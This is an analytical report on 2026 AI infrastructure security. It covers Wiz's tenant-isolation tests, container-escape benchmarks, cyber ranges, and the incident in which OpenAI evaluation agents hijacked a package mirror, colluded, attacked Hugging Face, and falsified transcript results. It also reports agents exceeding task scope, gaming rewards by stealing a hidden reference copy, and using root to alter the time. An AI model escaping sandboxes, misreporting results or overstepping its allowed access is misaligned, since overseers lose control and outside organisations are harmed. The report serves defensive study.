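An SAP customer could submit a training job that ran any code in a pod, and could choose some of the pod's settings. SAP's admission control rejected obviously dangerous settings, such as running as root, and a proxy in the same pod as the customer's code blocked most network connections. But admission control did not block two settings that let the job read the proxy's token and run under the proxy's user account, which was exempt from the network rules.

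Several services on the internal network did not require a login. A logging system exposed its configuration, including cloud keys to a store of logs (SAP says its service logs there are not sensitive). Six file shares contained code and training data, sorted by customer. The most damaging of these services was Tiller, a server from an old version of Helm, the tool that installs software packages on Kubernetes. Tiller exposed passwords with read and write access to SAP's image registry and Artifactory server. It also accepted requests to install software, which Wiz used to start a pod with cluster-admin rights.

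The cluster-admin rights came from Tiller, which accepted commands from anyone who could connect, and not from any credential the customer held. With these rights, Wiz could read customers' Secrets in plain text, and it retrieved those its own account had stored for Amazon's cloud, an SAP database and an image registry. It also found an SAP key that could change images on Google's registry. An attacker could have moved from one training job to systems outside the cluster. Wiz did not need to take over the nodes and did not report doing so, although cluster-admin rights would normally be enough for that too.

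SAP took longer than Replicate to fix its flaws. Wiz reported them on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first one on 16 February and replaced the exposed credentials, but twelve days later Wiz bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed fixes for all the flaws on 15 May. Wiz thought authentication on the internal services could have made this a minor incident, because the network restriction had been the main obstacle and there were almost no other defenses behind it.

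### Container escapes in 2025

Hillai Ben-Sasson and Andres Riancho of Wiz later tested what happens when the container itself fails, using a since-fixed flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw let a customer who supplied the container image reach the node's files. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) reports tests of the flaw at Microsoft Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. One test had a minor impact, another led to lateral movement that alerted the defenders, and the third ended in a complete takeover of the service. According to a summary of their talk, these were Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean respectively.

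At Replicate, the researchers reached the same kind of queue as before. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, shows that they got a password from the node for a central database through which customers' prompts and results passed. Replicate's February 2024 fixes could not prevent this because they did not hide passwords from someone who could read the node's files. A password valid only for the jobs on that node would have limited the exposure.

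At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's service for AI work, the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials. The researchers could use them to list more than 700 nodes and reach customers' Secrets, source code and models. As proof, they showed a Secret attached to a pod running Riancho's own container. If the node's credential had been limited to that node's pods, as Kubernetes now intends for kubelets, the same escape would have exposed only one machine's workloads.

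SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the abstract for a later version of the talk at a security conference, attributes the different outcomes to each service's design and security practices. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because the flaw was the same each time, but it wasn't controlled. The services also differed in purpose, and the researchers may have put more effort into one than another.

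| Test | Access to the node | What gave way | What came within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Inference API | Its identity, not root | Separation of the pod from the metadata service | Secrets in a shared cluster |
| Hugging Face, Spaces builds | None | Access rules on a shared image registry | Other customers' application images |
| Replicate, first test | None | Separation of trusted and untrusted containers in one pod | Customers' prompts and results |
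| SAP AI Core | None needed | Network rules inside the pod, then services without logins | Cluster-admin rights and customers' cloud credentials |
| Replicate, later test | The node's files | The container | Password to a central database of prompts and results |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace | The node's files | The container | Customers' Secrets, source code and models |

In four of the six cases, including SAP, one of the worst, the code never left its container. Better sandboxes are still worth having. Wiz advises platforms to assume that a container will fail and to put at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. Some of the stronger products also need checking. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel, but Wiz had confirmed that the NVIDIA flaw could expose the node's files to a gVisor sandbox too.

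### How far the evidence goes

These tests show that a path existed on each platform, but they are a poor guide to how many platforms have one. Wiz chose AI services because it believed they were more prone to such flaws than other cloud services, and it began its Hugging Face test with a list of common mistakes on Amazon's Kubernetes service. It then examined the NVIDIA software after finding in its earlier work that AI providers tend to run models and training in containers. Wiz does not report how many tests found nothing.

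Three successes out of three would be weak evidence even without this selection. If half of all platforms had such a path, tests on three randomly chosen platforms would still all succeed one time in eight.

Researchers also stop early, which makes the damage hard to judge. Once Wiz had shown that it could read a Secret or change a result, it had no reason to search everything else it could reach. Real attackers might have got further or run into a control that Wiz never met. Statements about impact therefore vary with the speaker. Wiz wrote in its reports on Replicate and SAP that no customer data was compromised. But Ben-Sasson told a reporter that "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The statements are consistent if "accessed" means that the researchers could open millions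 of files, not that they read them, and "compromised" means that the data fell into hostile hands.

Wiz sells cloud security, and Hugging Face became a customer, so confirmation from others matters. Replicate's account describes the same mechanism as Wiz's and also identifies the mistaken assumption behind it. Hugging Face confirmed that Wiz had run code on its systems and found shortcomings in its sandboxes, but did not go into detail. The fullest account of the SAP flaws is Wiz's own, though Wiz says SAP has acknowledged them on its website.

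Some of these findings apply more directly than others to clusters that train and evaluate models. An AI agent in an evaluation can usually run arbitrary code, which was nearly all an attacker needed at Hugging Face and Replicate. The attack on SAP also required control over the pod's settings, and the NVIDIA flaw required control over the container image. The operator of an evaluation normally decides both, so an agent would first have to obtain a credential that could submit jobs.

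### Hugging Face's fixes and the intrusion of 2026

Hugging Face is the only platform covered here with a known later intrusion into its clusters, so its fixes can be compared with what happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents got in through a malicious dataset in July 2026 and gained node-level access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own timeline, reports that an agent took a node's credentials from the metadata service. This technique closely resembled Wiz's. Hugging Face did not block pods across the whole cluster from reaching that service until after the incident, although Wiz had recommended this control two years earlier.

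Hugging Face may have acted on the advice and still been vulnerable in 2026. In 2024 it ran several clusters with more than one cloud provider, and its statement about stricter separation concerned the areas where models run. The 2026 intruders came in through the software that processes datasets. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face fixed the service Wiz had tested and left the same default in place elsewhere, though someone could also have undone the fix later. The 2024 statement mentions neither the metadata service nor the clusters that the fixes covered.

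At least one restriction was tighter in 2026. Wiz had used a node token to list every pod in the cluster, but the later intruder's node token did not allow this. Kubernetes had begun to limit what nodes can read in the meantime, so a routine upgrade may explain the difference.

Hugging Face made further changes after a separate incident in May 2024, when it detected unauthorized access to passwords and keys that customers had stored in Spaces. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) says that the company removed tokens belonging to whole organisations, added a key management service for Spaces secrets, and made tokens with narrower permissions the default. These measures protected customers' credentials, but the weaknesses that noze describes in 2026 were in the company's internal credentials. A connector shared by several clusters had cluster-admin rights because of a provisioning error,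 and a key for signing identity tokens was stored among Secrets that the intruder could read.

The intruder also created a privileged pod to gain root on a node, and Hugging Face has since introduced stricter admission control. Wiz's published test would not have revealed that the cluster allowed such pods. Wiz had made its case once it could read Secrets, and its report describes no attempt to create a privileged pod.

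## Experiments on whether AI agents can escape containers

People carried out the Wiz tests, but in 2026 two groups ran controlled experiments on whether an AI agent can take the first step alone, escaping a container and reading a file on the host machine. In March, researchers from the University of Oxford and UK AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a public set of escape problems. In December, the security company Escape described a smaller test.

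### How SandboxEscapeBench works

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put a model in a Docker container or a Kubernetes pod, inside a virtual machine with one deliberate weakness. The model succeeds if it submits a secret line of text stored in a file on the virtual machine. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which UK AISI says is hardened to keep the model away from real infrastructure.

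The model can run commands, usually as root in its container, and can connect to the internet. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. Nobody monitors the attempt or tries to stop it.

The 18 tasks cover three layers. Four involve orchestration (Kubernetes and the software around it), eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional who knows container escapes would need, from less than ten minutes at level 1 to one to two hours at level 5. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and mostly agreed, and their ratings never differed from the first expert's by more than two levels.

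Each layer can include both configuration mistakes and published software flaws, so the table groups the tasks by kind of weakness instead.

| Kind of weakness | Tasks | Level 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4–5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Configuration mistake | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Published flaw in the runc runtime | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Published flaw in orchestration software | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Published kernel flaw | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

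The six easiest tasks all involve configuration mistakes, such as a privileged container or a service account with too many permissions. An operator can correct these without waiting for a patch.

### Success rates in the first round

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at every task. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, meaning the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not credentials. The table shows the results for five of the models, with 95% confidence intervals.

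| Model | Successful attempts | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Success rates fell steeply as difficulty increased. At level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time (26–56%), and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 49% implies that it succeeded in nearly every attempt at levels 1 and 2. The best models of that time had little trouble escaping containers with basic configuration mistakes, but they never managed to exploit the harder orchestration and kernel flaws.

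The confidence intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about other weaknesses. They are calculated as if all the attempts were independent, but five attempts by one model at one task tend to have the same result. A different choice of 18 tasks could have changed the averages considerably.

The rates also depend on how often a model refuses or stops early. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills. But GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contained some form of refusal, often a demand for authorization. The Claude models almost never refused and usually continued until the budget ran out. An operator can't assume that a model would refuse or stop early as often under a different prompt.

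### More computation and newer models

Averaged over all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about $1, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. Results for individual tasks were less regular. In some tasks, the successful attempts all needed about the same amount of text, so extending a short attempt would help more than repeating it. In others, success came early in some attempts and late in others, so several short attempts might work as well as one long one.

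Marchand and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. With small budgets, both models escaped much sooner. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Finding the weakness was evidently a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5. An agent can get a similar hint from a public notice about a new vulnerability.

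Within two months of publication, newer models had done much better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the model damaged it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 attempts, and 47% to 65% of those failures also involved a broken sandbox.

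The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original limit, so better models account for only part of the improvement. The paper also gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 49% and 56%. Errors interrupted 13 of that model's attempts, and excluding them would bring the first figure close to the second. The main result holds despite both complications. By the spring, one model could solve every task that no model could solve in the first round.

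Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real system it would attract attention and cut the agent off. This is reasonable for a single attempt, but in a cluster, an agent that crashes its pod may get a new one, and a crash of the whole node would also interrupt the other pods on it.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. In two of them, the models used no container weakness and logged in to the virtual machine over the network with its well-known default credentials. The other two relied on a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed all four, but the first two closely resemble the Wiz tests that needed no escape.

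### Escape's test of eleven containers

The company Escape put AI agents in eleven containers and told them to read a random string from a file on the host. Nine containers had one configuration mistake each. The other two were hardened, one using runc alone and the other adding gVisor. Arnaud Fanthomme, a research scientist at Escape, reported the results in *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article in Help Net Security.

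Escape told the models that the exercise was authorized and that they would have to leave the container, but did not tell them how. It tested four Anthropic models in a total of 63 attempts, with a limit of $2 per attempt.

| Containers | Condition | Models that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Simple configuration mistake | Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku |
| 6 to 8 | Subtler configuration mistake | Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
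| 9 | Configuration mistake, tested separately | Opus 5.5 |
| 10 | Hardened runc | None |
| 11 | Hardened runc with gVisor | None |

Haiku, the cheapest model per token, escaped each of the first five containers on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents. Sonnet 5 escaped each in less than a minute. But across the first eight containers and the two hardened ones, Haiku cost more than twice as much as Sonnet 5 and escaped three fewer. When a stronger model couldn't escape a container, it tried between seven and 22 things and then stopped.

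Fanthomme concludes that a model's capability decides whether it escapes, and that safety training and careful prompting mattered far less than Escape had expected. The difference between Haiku and the other models supports the conclusion about capability. The evidence on prompting is weak because every container came with the same prompt, which described the exercise as authorized.

Both studies found that capable models nearly always escape containers with simple configuration mistakes. All nine of Escape's faulty containers had configuration mistakes, so only SandboxEscapeBench measures success against published flaws in the kernel or in orchestration software. Neither study measures how many real clusters have these weaknesses.

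### Whether a hardened container is enough

Escape's results support its title's advice to close the door, but they are much weaker evidence that a hardened container will hold an agent that is trying hard to escape.

Opus 5 tried to escape each hardened container three times and the other models apparently tried once each, for a total of six attempts per container. If each attempt had a 39% chance of success, all six would still fail about one time in twenty. The chance is surely far lower for a well-maintained container, but six attempts can't show that. Small chances also matter at the scale of AI training. If a model tried to escape from each of the roughly 26,000 pods in an average Amazon training run and succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, there would be two or three escapes per run. This is an upper estimate because most models in training don't try to escape, but neither experiment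 could have detected a success rate of one in 10,000.

The effort was also small, since a model that stops after 22 actions or runs out of money at $2 has not searched very hard. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a longer search by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. A researcher at the security company asked it to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer and counted three escapes.

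In the first round, the agent only crashed the host. The researcher then updated the kernel, and the agent escaped using flaws that developers had already fixed, though the fixes had not reached the researcher's version of Linux. For the third round, the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several failed approaches, and escaped by combining previously unknown flaws with one whose fix had not yet reached that version of Linux. Against Firecracker, a microVM system designed with few points of attack, the agent crashed the machine but did not escape.

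The experiment used one researcher's computer, which ran an old version of Linux with some of the processor's security protections switched off. The agent also started outside the virtual machine, so it may have learned more about the host than a confined agent could. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents would escape in cloud systems. It does show that an agent may need to work for hours and find new flaws to get past a barrier, and Escape's budget gave agents little opportunity to do either.

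SandboxEscapeBench leaves out unknown flaws because a fixed set of known ones makes results comparable between models. The hardened containers used by the company Escape had no weakness that it knew of. In both cases the experimenters decided in advance which weaknesses would exist, which an operator can't do. Correct container settings may not help if the kernel beneath them has a flaw that the container can reach, such as the publicly known one that agents used at OpenAI on 19 July 2026.

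Settings can still determine whether an attacker can reach a flaw. Fanthomme describes a vulnerability that had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years when the Chinese company Tencent found it in 2026, with help from an AI system for finding kernel bugs. The flaw lets a local user become root and, in one configuration, lets a virtual machine interfere with its host. On four of the five Linux distributions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw only because a device had been left open to everyone.

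Escape's test can't show whether gVisor is safer than hardened runc, because neither was breached. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never test competing isolation designs on the same benchmark. gVisor's result also may not apply to GPU nodes, since the NVIDIA flaw that Wiz tested affected gVisor too.

Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which regards a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Judging by the Trail of Bits test, the choice of virtual machine also matters. Trail of Bits also advises limiting how long agents can run and giving each one a fresh environment, which would make a 12-hour search harder.

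### From the host to the rest of the network

SandboxEscapeBench and Escape's test both end when the agent reads a file on the host. Reading a host file can be enough to begin lateral movement, as Wiz showed at DigitalOcean, but the escape rates from these experiments don't measure how likely an agent is to take over a cluster.

Other tests measure movement between machines in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. These tests usually start after the attacker has gained access to the network. The Last Ones, a range from UK AISI, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

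The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported results on this range from a joint evaluation with UK AISI. The most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, and the two best finished the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The range has no defenders, does not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route that its designers planted for the attacker to find.

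UK AISI removed that last advantage in a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to reassess their resilience now.

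GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve the hardest range, but an agent running on the same model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A model that can't solve that range may still do serious damage in a real cluster, where a single credential with too many permissions can let it skip many difficult steps.

Models that anyone can download are also improving. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models had similar results on three new ranges with stronger security, and neither completed the hardest. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared, so users can download the model and remove its safeguards.

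Most of these networks resemble office networks more than AI clusters. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) introduces a testbed specifically for lateral movement, but builds it around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts and computers. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking tests, argues that existing multi-machine benchmarks are too small and too static to support conclusions about large real networks. None of the ranges described here has an agent start in a pod and move from the node to the API server and then to other nodes.

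UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in conditions closer to those in an AI cluster. The institute tested an agent on a separate copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine, so it did not have to escape from a container. It found a five-step route to impersonating other users and reaching their workloads and data. One model found the route for less than £150. UK AISI's engineers could follow it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

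The copy had the same defences as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. This suggests that monitoring credential use can reveal an intruder that simpler alerts miss.

Test infrastructure can become a target. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent faced an agent defending the network. When the attacker could not reach its intended targets, it turned to the platform hosting the range, the management network and the defender's machine. In one experiment the two agents shared a management host, and the attacker read the defender's instructions there. These contained administrator credentials for the monitoring system and every machine it managed. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines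 with separate files.

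## The sandbox boundary at OpenAI and in other evaluations

The attacking agent in that last experiment gained its advantage from a machine that both sides used. OpenAI's agents also had access to a shared machine, a package mirror, and in July 2026 they reached the internet through it.

### What an evaluation sandbox has to do

An evaluation sandbox has to confine the code a model writes, limit what that code can contact, and keep the task's answers and other agents' runs out of reach. It also has to supply what the task needs, usually tools and software packages and sometimes a connection to another machine, and an agent can attack any of these.

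When a benchmark's answers are public, the network limit protects the test result as well as outside systems, because an agent with internet access can look the answers up. An agent can also get answers from inside the test. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding that copy, obtained the copy and submitted it as its own work. The attempt earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

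Runs need to be separate from each other for a similar reason. If agents can share results, their runs are no longer independent measurements of what one agent can do, and a weakness that one agent finds becomes available to the rest.

A faulty task can undermine the other protections. In another OpenAI training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had root privileges and used them to change the time. This also earned a reward. Running the browser without root privileges would have prevented this, as would giving the agent a task it could complete through the interface.

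Each task in ExploitGym gives the agent a program with a known flaw, running in a separate container, and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some tasks are impossible because no attack through the chosen flaw can succeed. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) were not solved by any model. The benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Either that estimate is too high or some models have retrieved the flag in impossible tasks without using the chosen flaw.

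### OpenAI's container service before July 2026

OpenAI's container service controlled each container's network access separately from the container itself. The ExploitGym containers ran inside virtual machines, so an agent that escaped its container still faced a second boundary.

Network rules varied between workloads. Some had no internet access, some could install packages through the mirror, and some could browse through a web cache that applied central rules. According to OpenAI (2026), agents in ExploitGym were permitted to use the network only to install packages through the mirror. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full abilities, so containment depended on the sandbox.

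The mirror, JFrog's Artifactory, could contact public package sites, which the containers could not. An agent that could choose what the mirror fetched would therefore in effect have an internet connection. A firewall around the containers would not prevent this, because the traffic would come from the mirror.

Many workloads used the same credential for the mirror. This is simple to manage, but it makes it harder to tell from the mirror's logs which run sent a request, and revoking the credential cuts off every run that relies on it. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address. METR adds that Artifactory does not keep different users' activity separate, so agents could notice the packages others were installing.

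### How agents gained control of the mirror

Agents first tried to reach the internet through the mirror while working on faulty tasks rather than hacking tests. On 8 May 2026, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to Google Drive files it could not open. It tried server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf, but the attempt failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same kind of attack, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access.

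Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload misused the web cache as an outbound channel, since it let them send data as well as read pages. They found six Hugging Face tokens that were already exposed on the public internet and used them to create a repository and a small web proxy on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence of a link between this episode and the July intrusion.

Agents had already been misusing the mirror when, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a previously unknown flaw in how it renewed credentials. The shared credential only allowed reading packages, but the flaw let the agents exchange it for an administrator's credential. They created their own administrator accounts, and by 29 June they could run code on the mirror.

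The boundary that failed was the mirror's check on a caller's authority. A separate credential for each run would probably not have stopped the attack, since the flaw could turn an ordinary credential into a powerful one, but it would have let OpenAI identify the run responsible. A firewall that let the mirror contact only the package sites it needed would have restricted which outside pages agents could fetch. A mirror with preloaded packages and no internet connection would have closed this route, but researchers would have had more work whenever a task needed a new package.

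### The warnings and the restart

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run using the mirror to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Stopping it then would have been too late to keep the agents from gaining administrator rights, but the first confirmed case of an agent running code on the mirror was still two days away. Instead, the agents continued for another week, until their traffic made the mirror unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account, altered settings and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the mirror offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

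Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The June alert worked, and responders identified its source within the evaluation, but they misjudged how serious it was. Even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how agents were using the mirror. A port sweep may look routine in a test that asks models to hack something, so responders need to know which machines belong to the test and treat activity anywhere else as an intrusion.

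OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The repair fixed the flaw that responders had found, but untrusted code could still reach the mirror, and the mirror could still reach the internet. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents got through the mirror again using a different, also previously unknown flaw. The earliest runs in METR's data had started about three hours before. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, so the first repair had left several others open.

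Removing the shared credential was also less effective than it might have been, because parts of the rebuilt mirror did not require a credential. On 9 July, the mirror issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents tried and failed to use their access to gain administrator rights, but on 13 July they took control of the mirror by another route.

The rebuild also could not change what the model had learned. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old mirror gave unintended internet access. During one of the training runs that contributed to this model, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. OpenAI had erased the old mirror's contents, but it resumed testing with a model that had practice in looking for unintended access routes.

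### Root on the virtual machine

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that had gained root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox, the second agent to do so that day. Agents did not need root to reach the internet, since others had reached it without root the day before. Root did not let the agent bypass the controls, presumably because a system outside the virtual machine enforced them, but the agent could go through the mirror instead.

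OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described models gaining privileges and moving through the research environment until they reached a node with internet access. The company's later technical report describes a shorter route, through the mirror, before the attack on Hugging Face. The node in the first statement may have been the machine that ran the mirror.

Root on the virtual machine gave agents some control over the evidence. METR found that agents outside their containers could interfere with the software that ran their commands and make transcripts show false results. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 agents had done this, which suggests that many copied the escape from the agents that discovered it. METR found false results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%), and all of them appeared to be small tests.

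Keeping the log on another machine would not have prevented this, because the false results came from software inside the virtual machine and the log recorded what it received. The transcripts still showed the steps agents took to set up the deception. An evaluator could also compare a transcript with network records from outside the virtual machine, which would be harder for the agent to change.

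Agents also tried to use the mirror to attack the evaluation itself. The mirror stored container images as well as software packages. Starting on 9 July, an agent exploited another previously unknown flaw to make the mirror save an image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted one. If OpenAI's service had started a target container from that image, the agent would have controlled the program it was supposed to hack. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the image. A service that checks each image against a fingerprint stored outside the mirror would have rejected the substitute.

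### What METR and Redwood Research examined

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, made a partial outside check of these events. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. Their data came mostly from 7 to 13 July and consisted mainly of the 1,300 transcripts and a copy of messages agents left on the mirror.

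They found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through the mirror, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was at least 20,000, the 1,200 were at most about 6% of them. METR can say little about the others because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had communicated through the mirror.

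Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, and some ran for several days. One wrote in its reasoning: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions from Hugging Face, while METR concludes that most agents were looking there for information about the program that would score them. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out from published information how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce a correct answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check, and the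 flags would have earned a full score.

METR bases its view on an AI classification of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' transcripts, though these motives often overlapped. If METR is right, better protection for the answers on Hugging Face would not have removed the main reason for attacking it. Isolation could not have kept the flags secret either, because the agents could calculate them. The benchmark needed a secret value that its creators had not published.

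The investigators could not run the internal research model or directly access data from OpenAI's infrastructure, though they could request more data and sometimes received it. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and everything after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

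The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, because there was so much text. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an article by The Decoder, describes the wider access that METR wants for such inquiries, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

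METR's findings are good evidence that agents cooperated on a large scale and knew they were exceeding their task. The findings do not confirm OpenAI's account of the June alert or the refused connection on 9 July, and OpenAI is the only source for both.

### Root inside a customer's container at Modal

OpenAI's agents also gained root in a container at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code, but this did not give them control of Modal's platform. One customer had set up an application for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the application compiled and ran code that people submitted, and anyone on the internet could reach it without logging in. On 9 July, the agents used it to run their own code and then gained root inside the customer's container.

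Modal says its isolation held and the attack affected no other customer's workload. OpenAI and METR also say the agents did not compromise the underlying platform. Root access gave the agents control of one customer's application, but they did not cross from the container to its host. They had little reason to attack the host, because they wanted a more convenient internet connection and the container already had one. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well Modal's isolation would withstand a serious attempt.

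The container was still useful to the agents, who ran scripts in it, contacted outside services from it and later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. It also gave access to email credentials, according to METR. One agent considered using them to ask a dataset's owner for access, but decided against it after another agent objected.

The missing control was a login on the customer's application. Modal says customers can expose a sandbox without authentication but that this is never the default. Restricting outbound traffic would also have made the container much less useful as a relay. The application needed to receive code and return results, which does not usually require a connection to the whole internet.

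### Tests with an open internet connection

In several other evaluations in 2026, models reached the internet without escaping anything. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

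The models were playing a capture-the-flag game, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found that it could reach a real company's network and carried out its task there. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic said that the models had not deliberately tried to leave the test environment and that Claude had not exploited "any complex vulnerabilities".

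Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude misuses an open connection. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many of the runs had internet access and how many gave the model a reason to use it. The false instruction may also have contributed, since a model told it is in a closed simulation has some reason to treat any system it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

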